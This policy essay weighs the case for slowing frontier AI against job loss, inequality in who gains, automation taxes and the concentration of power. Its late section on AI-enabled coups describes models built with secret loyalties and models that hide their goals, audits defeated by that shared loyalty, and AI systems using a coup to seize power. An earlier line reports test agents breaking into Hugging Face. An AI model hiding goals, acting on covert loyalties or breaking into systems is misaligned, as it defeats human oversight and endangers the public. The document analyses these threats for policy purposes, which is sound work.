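Both approaches model everyone as a single "representative household" that receives the average gain, so they cannot represent one person losing a job while another gets rich. The following illustration uses Jones's figures to show how much this matters, but it is not from Jones.

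Suppose utility is logarithmic and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. AI brings a one-off chance of death, p, and permanently multiplies the survivors' consumption by G. A household is indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it when

(1 − p)(6 + ln G) = 6

The figure of six, which matches Jones's calibration, is the value of a single year of life. A whole remaining life, valued at $10 million, is worth about 250 years of consumption. The single-year figure is the right one here because the length of life multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels out.

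A household whose consumption doubles would accept a risk of about 10%. One whose consumption rises by a tenth would accept about 1.6%, and one whose consumption falls shouldn't accept any risk.

Now take ten households that start out equal, and let AI double their total consumption. The table shows four ways of dividing the gain.

| Division of the gain | Consumption of nine households (before AI = 1) | Risk each would accept | Consumption of the tenth | Risk it would accept |
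|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.0 | 10% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Nearly all to one household | 1.1 | 1.6% | 10.1 | 28% |
| The same, after a transfer | 1.5 | 6.3% | 6.5 | 24% |
| Nine households lose income | 0.9 | 0 | 11.9 | 29% |

A representative household would accept a 10% risk in every row, because average consumption always doubles. In a vote on a 5% risk, all ten households would be in favour if they shared the gain equally, but nine would be against it if nearly all the gain went to the tenth. Those nine would vote in favour if a transfer raised their consumption to 1.5.

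Unequal gains lower the risk most people would accept, and redistribution raises it. But redistribution doesn't make AI safer, so a government could use it to win support for a danger it ought to reduce. People also have to believe the money will come, because they face the danger whether or not it does. If the nine households thought the transfer had only a 50% chance of arriving, they would accept a risk of about 4% and vote no.

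The curvature of the utility function affects how much risk households would accept more than it affects which households would accept more. At γ = 2, a household whose consumption doubles would accept a 7.7% risk, and one whose consumption rises by a tenth would accept 1.5%. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble on higher living standards, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With logarithmic utility, a household on a tenth of average consumption would accept a risk of about 16% to double its consumption, while one on ten times the average would accept about 8%. The poor household's willingness to take that risk depends on it actually getting its share of the gains.

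### Disputed odds, future people and consent

Jones's answers are very sensitive to the probability of disaster. Raising it from 1% to 2% a year cuts the recommended period of AI use from 40 years to zero, and experts disagree by much more than that. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At γ = 2, even a 5% risk is slightly more than 10% growth alone would justify, but a 10% risk is well below the 29% that would be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate. For someone using this model to persuade a government, studying AI's medical prospects might be more useful than arguing over whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

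A risk that is tolerable once also stops being tolerable when people take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, and calls this figure his Faust parameter. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

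Extinction would prevent all future generations from living. In Jones's model, this is a strong reason for caution if AI doesn't extend life. When people discount the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. This result assumes that the choice is now or never. Jones recognises that waiting until AI is safer may be better, and the more people value later generations, the less a few years' wait should matter to them.

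In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. On life expectancy alone, launching it immediately would then be worth any risk of universal death below 97%. The limit falls to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to life expectancy. When Bostrom allows for safety research, he often finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the finished system.

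Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. But he leaves out most questions about who would receive the benefits. A poor person who couldn't afford the new medicine would face the same risk of extinction and get little in return.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people care about more than their own lifespan, such as future generations. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. The objection also applies to Jones, whose $10 million figure comes from how Americans value small, ordinary risks to individuals. People may feel very differently about a risk of everyone dying at once, and Jones says that this could justify more caution.

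Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient can refuse a risky operation, but if every person on Earth could refuse AI in the same way, one refusal would stop it. Häggström therefore asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In the ten-household example, a majority would reject a 5% risk when one household gets nearly all the gain, even though the average household would accept it. A company's owners, who decide what to build, would be close to the position of the tenth household.

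AI companies may not be free to choose how much growth to give up for safety. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies race to build AGI if the market is large enough, even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. A rule for when to stop is of little use to a company that expects its rivals to carry on. One remedy that can help in the model is consolidation, which would leave the decision to fewer companies.

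## Whether slowing frontier AI would slow job loss

Supporters of pacing hope that slower progress at the frontier would give workers time to adjust as well as make AI safer. AI affects jobs in three stages, each with its own speed: developers train a more capable model, they release it, and employers reorganise work around it. Pacing would mainly slow the first two stages, but people lose jobs, or never get hired, in the third.

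### Training, release and adoption

Adoption can lag far behind invention and then happen quickly. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) notes that the steam engine transformed manufacturing only when firms rearranged their factories around it. In 1913 and 1914, Ford reorganised its Highland Park plant around the moving assembly line. Within eighteen months, output per worker had tripled and annual staff turnover had reached 370%.

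American employers are still early in adopting AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

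Many more jobs could therefore be lost even under a limit on training. Suppose today's models could eventually replace 6 million workers but have replaced only 1 million so far, and the next generation could replace another 3 million. Stopping training now would hold off the last 3 million losses, but the other 5 million could still happen. A freeze might even bring them forward, through two effects that nobody has measured. Some firms put off big changes because a better model is always a few months away, and a freeze would remove that reason to wait. Developers with no new model to sell would also have more reason to help customers use the old one.

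Limits on release affect jobs more directly, since an employer can't adopt a model it can't get. If a testing agency holds a model back for six months, the workers whom only that model could replace keep their jobs at least six months longer. But the developer may already be using the model internally, which is why Amodei's November outline would let the government block internal use too.

Slowing the adoption of AI has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't directly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. If Congress had taxed every firm that replaced a paralegal with AI, OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was testing them itself. Such a tax might eventually reduce the revenue that pays for training, but it wouldn't make AI companies supervise their tests more closely.

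AI laboratories are employers too, though, and they have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would in effect slow adoption in one occupation, AI research. Lifland estimates that it would give other white-collar workers about five more months at most.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The largest estimate of AI's possible effect concerns people who were never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present and got about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in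 industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

According to the study, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The trend used to measure the gap may also be unreliable. *“Missing” Workers and “Missing” Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, criticised an earlier count of 5 million missing jobs for assuming that the forces behind job growth before the pandemic would continue. If the white-collar trend overstates growth since 2019 by just half a percentage point a year, the gap of 1.5 million jobs shrinks by more than 1 million.

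The fall of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 is a more reliable figure because it doesn't depend on a trend. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Finance, information and business services normally add jobs outside recessions, but Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that they had cut jobs on net for three years despite solid economic growth. AI is also not the only possible cause of these losses. According to Quartz (2026), the heads of Meta and Salesforce admitted to over-hiring during the pandemic, and workers laid off by large technology companies had worked there for about two years on average, which suggests that the companies were reversing those hires.

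Payroll records allow a better test. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records for individual workers through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

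The 16% figure controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so it wouldn't result from companies cutting staff across the board because borrowing became expensive. The result also holds when the economists exclude technology firms, or jobs that people can do remotely. The figure doesn't give the number of jobs lost, because part of a relative fall can come from growth in less exposed occupations.

Later research supports part of this. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had found that employers mainly adjusted employment rather than pay. Both results can be true if pay within occupations stays steady but fewer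 graduates enter the better-paid ones.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found nearly the reverse. Writing for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure to AI by how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. Highly exposed occupations had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable change in employment. The employment finding doesn't rule out the payroll result, because an occupation's total employment may hardly change if employers hire fewer 23-year-olds and keep everyone else. The decline in wage growth was greatest among the lowest earners and insignificant among the highest, so it may partly reflect the end of the unusually fast pay rises that low-paid workers got during the pandemic.

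Employers report less change than they expected. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two years of McKinsey's business survey. In last year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

There is fairly good evidence that AI has affected young people entering occupations exposed to it, but its effect on total employment remains uncertain. This pattern is consistent with employers not replacing workers who leave, rather than laying people off, which harms people looking for a first job. Any effects so far came from existing models, so limiting future training wouldn't undo them.

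### Why economists would slow automation

Slower adoption makes the economy less productive for a while, so anyone arguing for it has to explain why the speed employers choose is too fast. Three economic models of earlier automation, in which machines and software took over routine work, each support a small, temporary tax, but for different reasons.

In *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024), the problem is that workers are slow to leave the jobs that automation disrupts. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs move to undisrupted work each year, so about three-quarters would still be there after a decade. Meanwhile, the machines they compete with get cheaper, which pushes down their wages. Routine workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. A tax on the machines raises their price and so supports the wages of everyone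 still competing with them. As workers leave, the tax helps fewer people and should fall.

In Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024), a displaced worker may earn a decent wage again in ten years but can't borrow against it to pay this year's rent. The firm that automates the job compares profits over time at the market interest rate, without accounting for the worker's inability to borrow. Slowing automation gives up some later output in return for more income when displaced workers need it most. Under the best policy in their model, half of the eventual automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16.

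*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) argues for a robot tax because older workers chose their occupations before robots became cheap and can't choose again. A government could help them through the income tax, but it can't tell a routine worker from a highly paid one who cuts his hours to qualify for the same help. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine and highly paid workers, which makes cutting hours less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more help. Young people can still choose their occupations, and supporting routine wages permanently would draw them into jobs that machines will take. The best tax therefore ends when the older generation retires.

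| Model | Whom the tax helps | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers stuck in jobs with falling pay | 7.5–10% in 1985–95, falling to as little as 1% by 2020 |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers who can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade, roughly zero by year 25 |
| Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro | Older workers who can't change occupation | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades from 2018, then zero |

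The benefits are modest. Lehr and Restrepo put the harm to routine workers at 1% to 3% of their welfare, and their tax would turn it into a gain of up to 1%. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the tax gives workers in automated occupations a gain equivalent to 0.80% of consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The overall gain was 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's earlier working paper (2022), so its size evidently depends heavily on the details of the model. The tax in the third model also requires the government to promise to let it end. That promise would be hard to keep, because in every later decade the government would be tempted to renew the tax for whoever was doing routine work by then.

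*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds another reason for a tax. People who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to firms other than the one that laid them off. If there are ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the fall in demand that its automation causes, and the proposed tax would charge it for the other nine-tenths. To set this tax, a government would have to observe how much each firm automates.

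These taxes fall on the use of a technology. Lehr and Restrepo are much less favourable to slowing the technology itself. Suppose firms could install 100 machines, with savings spread evenly from nearly nothing to $100 a day per machine. A tax of $10 a day per machine leads firms to do without the ten least useful ones, which would have saved only about $50 a day in total. Owners of the other ninety pay $900 a day in tax, which the government can give to displaced workers. Now suppose there is no tax, but slower research makes every machine $10 a day less useful. Firms leave out the same ten machines, so workers get the same protection. But the other ninety save $900 a day less, and nobody receives that money.

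For this reason, faster technological progress is always an improvement in Lehr and Restrepo's model if the right tax is in place. Without a tax, slower progress could in principle help if displaced workers became much poorer, moved slowly to new jobs and faced a technology that improved quickly from the start. Lehr and Restrepo estimate no such gain for routine jobs, but AI may fit those conditions better than the machines of the 1980s did. The model leaves out loss of control, so it counts against slowing AI to protect jobs but not against slowing it for safety.

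The tax rates also don't carry over easily to AI. If the cost of doing a task with AI halves every year, a 10% tax adds only about seven weeks to the time before AI becomes cheaper than a human worker. A government that wanted to slow adoption by years would need a far higher tax or a rule such as Illinois's ban on replacing community college teachers with AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) does consider AI specifically. It finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive work start to think about switching to manual jobs, which it suggests could happen soon.

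### How fast people can change jobs

Slower change can help if it lets displaced workers find new jobs as fast as old ones are lost. In an invented example, AI displaces 7.5 million workers, and 1 million of them can find new work each year. If the losses are spread over five years, 1.5 million people lose their jobs each year, so the number without work grows by half a million a year and reaches 2.5 million. If the losses are spread over ten years, 750,000 people lose their jobs each year, and all of them can find new work.

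A pause in training might delay job losses without spreading them out. If employers start a year later but make the same changes over the same length of time, five years, 2.5 million people are still without work at the end. The extra year helps only if somebody uses it to get more people into new jobs.

| Case | Losing jobs each year | Finding new work each year (maximum) | Without work when the losses end | Total years of work lost |
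|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses over five years | 1.5 million | 1 million | 2.5 million | 9.4 million |
| Losses over ten years | 0.75 million | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| One-year pause, then five years | 1.5 million | 1 million | 2.5 million | 9.4 million |
| The same pause, used to improve retraining | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 4.7 million |
| No pause, much better retraining | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 0 | 0 |

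The last column adds up the time people spend without work, including the years it takes to clear the backlog. Helping 50% more people into new work each year has the same effect as doubling the period over which jobs are lost. If Lifland's upper estimate of five months lengthened that period from five years to nearly five and a half, about 2.1 million people would still be without work at the end of it.

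The example assumes that everyone waits, but in Levy Yeyati's model some displaced workers leave the labour force for good when they see a long queue for retraining and falling wages in the jobs they hope to enter. Faster adoption causes more people to leave, even if AI takes over the same amount of work in the end. Firms adopt AI too quickly because each ignores the crowding it causes for other firms' former employees.

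Levy Yeyati recommends that governments invest in retraining and then let adoption accelerate, rather than simply slow it, because the best speed in his model rises as retraining improves. His results depend on assumptions about how easily people get discouraged, and in reality some who give up do return. But his reasoning matches the last row of the table, where the losses come just as fast and no backlog forms.

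*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. The range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how this affects the demand for labour. At first sight the labour market could easily cope, since the estimate averages about a million workers a year and 5 million leave their employers in a typical month, according to National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024).

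The same article shows why that comparison can mislead. It cites a well-known estimate that competition from Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment by about 90,000 jobs a year between 1990 and 2007, which is also tiny next to 5 million a month. Yet Lehr and Restrepo cite research in which the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's earnings over 1992–2007, and EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* describes large and lasting effects on the most exposed places. Most people who change employers don't have to change occupation or leave a town whose main industry is shrinking. EIG adds that an "AI shock" to white-collar workers is so far only a possibility.

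Retirements will open many jobs, but often not ones displaced office workers can do. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, projects that the US labour force will shrink by 5.9 million by 2032, mainly because of ageing. It expects the biggest shortages where AI can help least, while AI's effects fall almost entirely on well-paid white-collar work. The million a year in the example therefore depends less on the number of vacancies than on how many people can move from one kind of work to the other.

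### What to do with the time

Workers usually need a qualification to move into a growing job. Ramírez and her co-authors estimate that only one in seven of the workers who need new jobs could move with little or no retraining, and that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Governments could use a slowdown to shorten courses, recognise experience gained elsewhere and expand the colleges that train nurses and electricians. These changes take too long to make in the month that a factory or call centre closes.

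They could also find out which programmes work. RAISE US plans to test several in four states. These include wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job, and payments to companies that retrain workers instead of laying them off. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that the group's policy lab will take no corporate money, although the wider effort does. Such tests are worth doing early because past programmes have a poor record. Beraja and Zorzi note that programmes to help people into work often have mixed results. Lehr and Restrepo cite research finding that the main American scheme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income they lost, partly because officials struggled to establish who had lost a job to trade.

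Money can replace some of this. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that their tax helps people in automated occupations as much as wage supplements worth about $20,000 per worker would. Supplements for 7.5 million people would total about $150 billion. *The AI Layoff Trap* recommends payments at first and retraining over the longer run, since generous payments alone might weaken the incentive to retrain.

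Retraining does little for people who have never had a job. Heck testified to the Senate that secretarial, bookkeeping and customer service jobs are "gateway" jobs, from which people move up to better-paid ones. Five of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateways. But the Burning Glass Institute says AI is also "opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them". Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would use some of the revenue from AI to create jobs directly in care, education and public services. Unlike retraining, this could give young people a first job.

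Governments can act without waiting for a slowdown in frontier AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that governments should help workers now, even though the pace of job loss is uncertain. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* expects AI's effects to be uneven, so it favors targeted measures that officials can adapt over sweeping ones.

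But delay also has drawbacks for workers. Young people are expected to be the ones who can adapt, and in the robot-tax model they do so by choosing an occupation with full knowledge of what is coming. A student who starts a four-year degree during an open-ended slowdown doesn't have that knowledge. She may train for work that AI automates a year after she graduates, or avoid work that would have been safe. Employers may also put off hiring and investment while they wait to see when the limits end.

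A slowdown can delay new jobs as well as the loss of old ones. In the example of 7.5 million workers, suppose that AI itself creates some of the million new jobs a year, and that spreading the change over ten years cuts the total to 600,000 a year. Then 1.5 million people are out of work at the end of the ten years, and workers lose 9.4 million years of work in all, the same as when the change took five years.

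A limit on training holds back both the models that would replace people and those that would create new jobs for them. A limit on adoption can be more selective. For example, a state could require human teachers in its colleges and still let the colleges use AI to teach courses they could not offer before.

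## Whether safety rules concentrate wealth and power

A safety rule can make AI easier to control but leave fewer people with power over it. Small developers may be unable to afford the required tests, and officials may favor companies they already know when granting licenses. A government that restricts a dangerous model also has to decide who can keep using it.

Frontier AI is already concentrated, though, mainly because it costs so much. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, notes that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had by then led the rankings on a demanding science test. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

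Leaving AI companies unregulated could concentrate the industry further. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) imagines governments exempting AI companies from ordinary rules because they are desperate for growth and worried about foreign rivals. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics. Security concerns then make them partners of the state, and they can cut off any firm they dislike from AI it depends on. Carvalho presents this as an extreme scenario, not a forecast. Still, the effect of a safety rule has to be compared with a market that may be concentrating anyway.

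### What a fixed cost does to small companies

Suppose that testing, auditing and securing a frontier model costs $50 million a year, whoever builds it. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 50% for one that earns $100 million. The table adds a company with revenue between these two and compares three ways of paying the cost.

| Annual revenue | Every company pays | Companies below $500 million are exempt | An agency tests all three and charges a levy on revenue |
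|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million (0.1%) | $50 million (0.1%) | $148 million (0.3%) |
| $600 million | $50 million (8.3%) | $50 million (8.3%) | $1.8 million (0.3%) |
| $100 million | $50 million (50%) | 0 | $0.3 million (0.3%) |

The exemption protects the smallest company, but a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes a tenth of its revenue, and might prefer to sell itself to a larger rival. The levy has no such jump, and the largest company pays nearly all of it. But the levy can cover only the tests, and each company still has to fix any problems found in testing.

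Exempting companies with low revenue also leaves a safety gap, because a start-up can train a dangerous model with investors' money before it sells anything. Amodei's June proposal would instead cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026).

How much a safety rule burdens newcomers depends on the level of that threshold. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, training a model with the 10^25 operations in the Sanders-Casar bill costs about $14 million, so spending $50 million on compliance would more than triple the developer's outlay. At 10^27 operations, training costs about $1.4 billion and compliance adds less than 4%. A rule that covers only the largest models does little to keep newcomers out, because anyone who can afford the training can afford the tests. But if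 the threshold stays fixed while chips get cheaper, it will cover smaller developers each year, and better methods may let someone build a dangerous model without reaching it.

Delay can hurt a new company more than fees do. A start-up with $300 million in the bank that spends $50 million a month would run out of money by the end of a six-month hold on its only model. Google could fund itself through the same hold with advertising revenue.

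### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence from other regulation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which regulators began enforcing in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for tasks such as placing advertisements and measuring audiences. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after that date. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%.

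A market can become more concentrated even while its largest firm loses business. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Suppose one vendor has 50 customers and ten others have five each. If the large vendor loses three customers and the small ones lose 12 between them, total use falls by 15% and concentration rises by 18%, close to what the economists found.

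Johnson and colleagues suggest two explanations. Larger firms have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer larger vendors because their products are better. The increase in concentration came mostly from vendors that use personal data, which the law targeted, so the law is a likely cause.

The study measures which vendors websites used, not the vendors' revenue. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the changes in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, persisted. Goldberg explains in *Balancing act* that a law restricting data collection can change what companies record as well as what customers do, which complicates other research on the GDPR. The vendor study mostly avoids this problem because it looks at the vendors themselves.

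Unlike the GDPR, which covered firms of almost every size, a rule for frontier AI would cover only a handful. But the economists' explanation about customers' preferences could still apply. A hospital may want an AI supplier that has passed the government's tests, or one rich enough to pay if something goes wrong. An exempt start-up would then save $50 million on compliance but lose the contract. Governments could let small developers volunteer for the same tests at public expense.

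### Who may use a restricted model

Licensing also gives officials power over companies. An agency that can block a model can threaten to do so for unrelated reasons, and a company waiting for approval has good reason not to criticise the government. Amodei would reportedly allow the government to block a model only over hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three, with safeguards against political favouritism. A right to appeal in court would also help, though judges can't assess much if the evidence is secret.

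Companies also make such decisions themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Anthropic may have chosen well, but for two months it decided who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

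Forethought argues that one actor alone should almost never have a dangerous capability, and that how many people should have it depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access, in Forethought's view |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, and later a wider group |
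| AI research | Employees of the developer and outside auditors |
| Political and strategic advice | Usually everyone, or at least all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

Project Glasswing roughly follows the second row. The table also shows why "restrict" and "spread" describe the choice poorly. A government could do both by limiting access to weapons research to a few supervised people and leaving strategic advice open to all.

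### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the strongest check on what AI companies can charge. Anyone with enough chips can run one, so hosting companies compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. The developer of a slightly better closed model can then charge only slightly more. If a government banned the open model, customers would have to pay whatever the remaining companies asked. An open-weight model also keeps working for a newspaper or opposition party that its developer or the government wants to cut off.

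The same features make open-weight models hard to control. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with a model on their own machines. A law requiring people to wait before using a new model for AI research would be nearly impossible to enforce for open-weight models.

How much harm this does depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The gap is longer when measured against models that developers haven't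 released yet.

Keeping a closed model from the public therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year to repair their software before hackers can download something similar. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects hacking abilities like Mythos's to reach competitors and eventually open models. It adds that this would let a smaller group disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment. So open-weight models make it harder for one company to dominate, but they could also help a small group of plotters who own no AI company.

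An American ban on releasing open-weight models would do little about this while the best ones are Chinese. How long Chinese developers can stay this close depends partly on chip controls and on how freely they can train on the outputs of American models. Under a ban, American customers would lose Ergo and have to choose between a few closed American models and Kimi. A narrower rule would require testing each model before release and withholding only those that gave substantial help with designing a pathogen. Even people who prefer resilience to restriction might accept that rule.

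### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Unequal access matters most if it lets someone take over the government. A coup has always needed many people, because soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and civil servants have to keep the state running. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers stay loyal to their institutions and expect each other to do the same. Forethought identifies three ways AI much more capable than today's could remove this protection.

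Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a lawful-sounding reason to demand that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis nobody might decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Developers could also build in secret loyalties. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey him could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, and the military could eventually buy one of these models. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They wouldn't need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

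This is reasoning from scenarios, and no one can reliably say how likely they are. Researchers have trained models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but Forethought says this kind of deception is still basic and easy to discover. A secret loyalty would be most dangerous if one developer were so far ahead that outside auditors had only much weaker AI to check its work.

Solving loss of control wouldn't prevent such a coup, because an AI that reliably follows instructions would follow a plotter's too. A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, with few people left to supervise those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they could use the coup to take power for themselves.

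### One project or several

The most drastic safety measure would be to merge the leading AI laboratories into a single national project. A commission of the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, compares having one project with having several.

Safety is the main argument for a merger. A single project has no domestic rival to beat, so it can spend longer on tests. By combining everyone's chips, it might build a larger lead over China and use part of that lead to pause before superintelligence. It would also have fewer systems to protect from thieves, and the government would help protect them. Running several projects can also add chances of an accident. If each of five projects has a 3% chance of losing control of its AI, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 14%.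 If they all use the same methods and make the same mistakes, the chance is closer to 3%.

Each of these advantages is uncertain. China might merge its own laboratories in response and try harder to steal the American models. Pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult, however large its lead. Teams inside the project could still race one another. Competition also gives companies some reason to expose one another's faults and publish safety research, and these incentives would disappear.

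The effect on power is clearer. With one project, nobody outside would understand its systems well enough to audit them for secret loyalties, and the project could not trust audits by its own AI, which might share those loyalties. The armed forces would buy all their AI from one supplier, so a single flaw could affect all their systems. With several projects of similar capability, one company's models could monitor another's. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep them for itself and the president.

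Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. Forethought puts the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and someone who thought it was 50% might well accept more risk of a coup. It also assumed in 2024 that governments could fairly easily regulate racing between separate companies. By December 2026 the US government had obtained a voluntary accord on pacing but no law, which makes having several projects look somewhat worse than it did.

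The choice between a national project and separate companies may matter less than how governments carry it out, because the two can be set up in fairly similar ways. A national project could be limited to the initial training and safety testing of models, and have to share nearly-frontier versions with several companies that adapt and sell them. Separate companies could need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also examines a project run jointly by several governments, which could keep any one leader from controlling it, but Forethought calls the series work in progress and doesn't currently plan to continue it.

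### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies could also slow down together without merging, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements. Suppose four companies each earn $40 billion a year from their models and spend $25 billion on developing the next one. A company that waits a year alone loses customers, but if all four wait, each can save up to $25 billion without losing customers to the others. The public may get safer AI, but subscribers pay the same for a product that improves more slowly, and the owners keep the savings.

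Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay. He wanted the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

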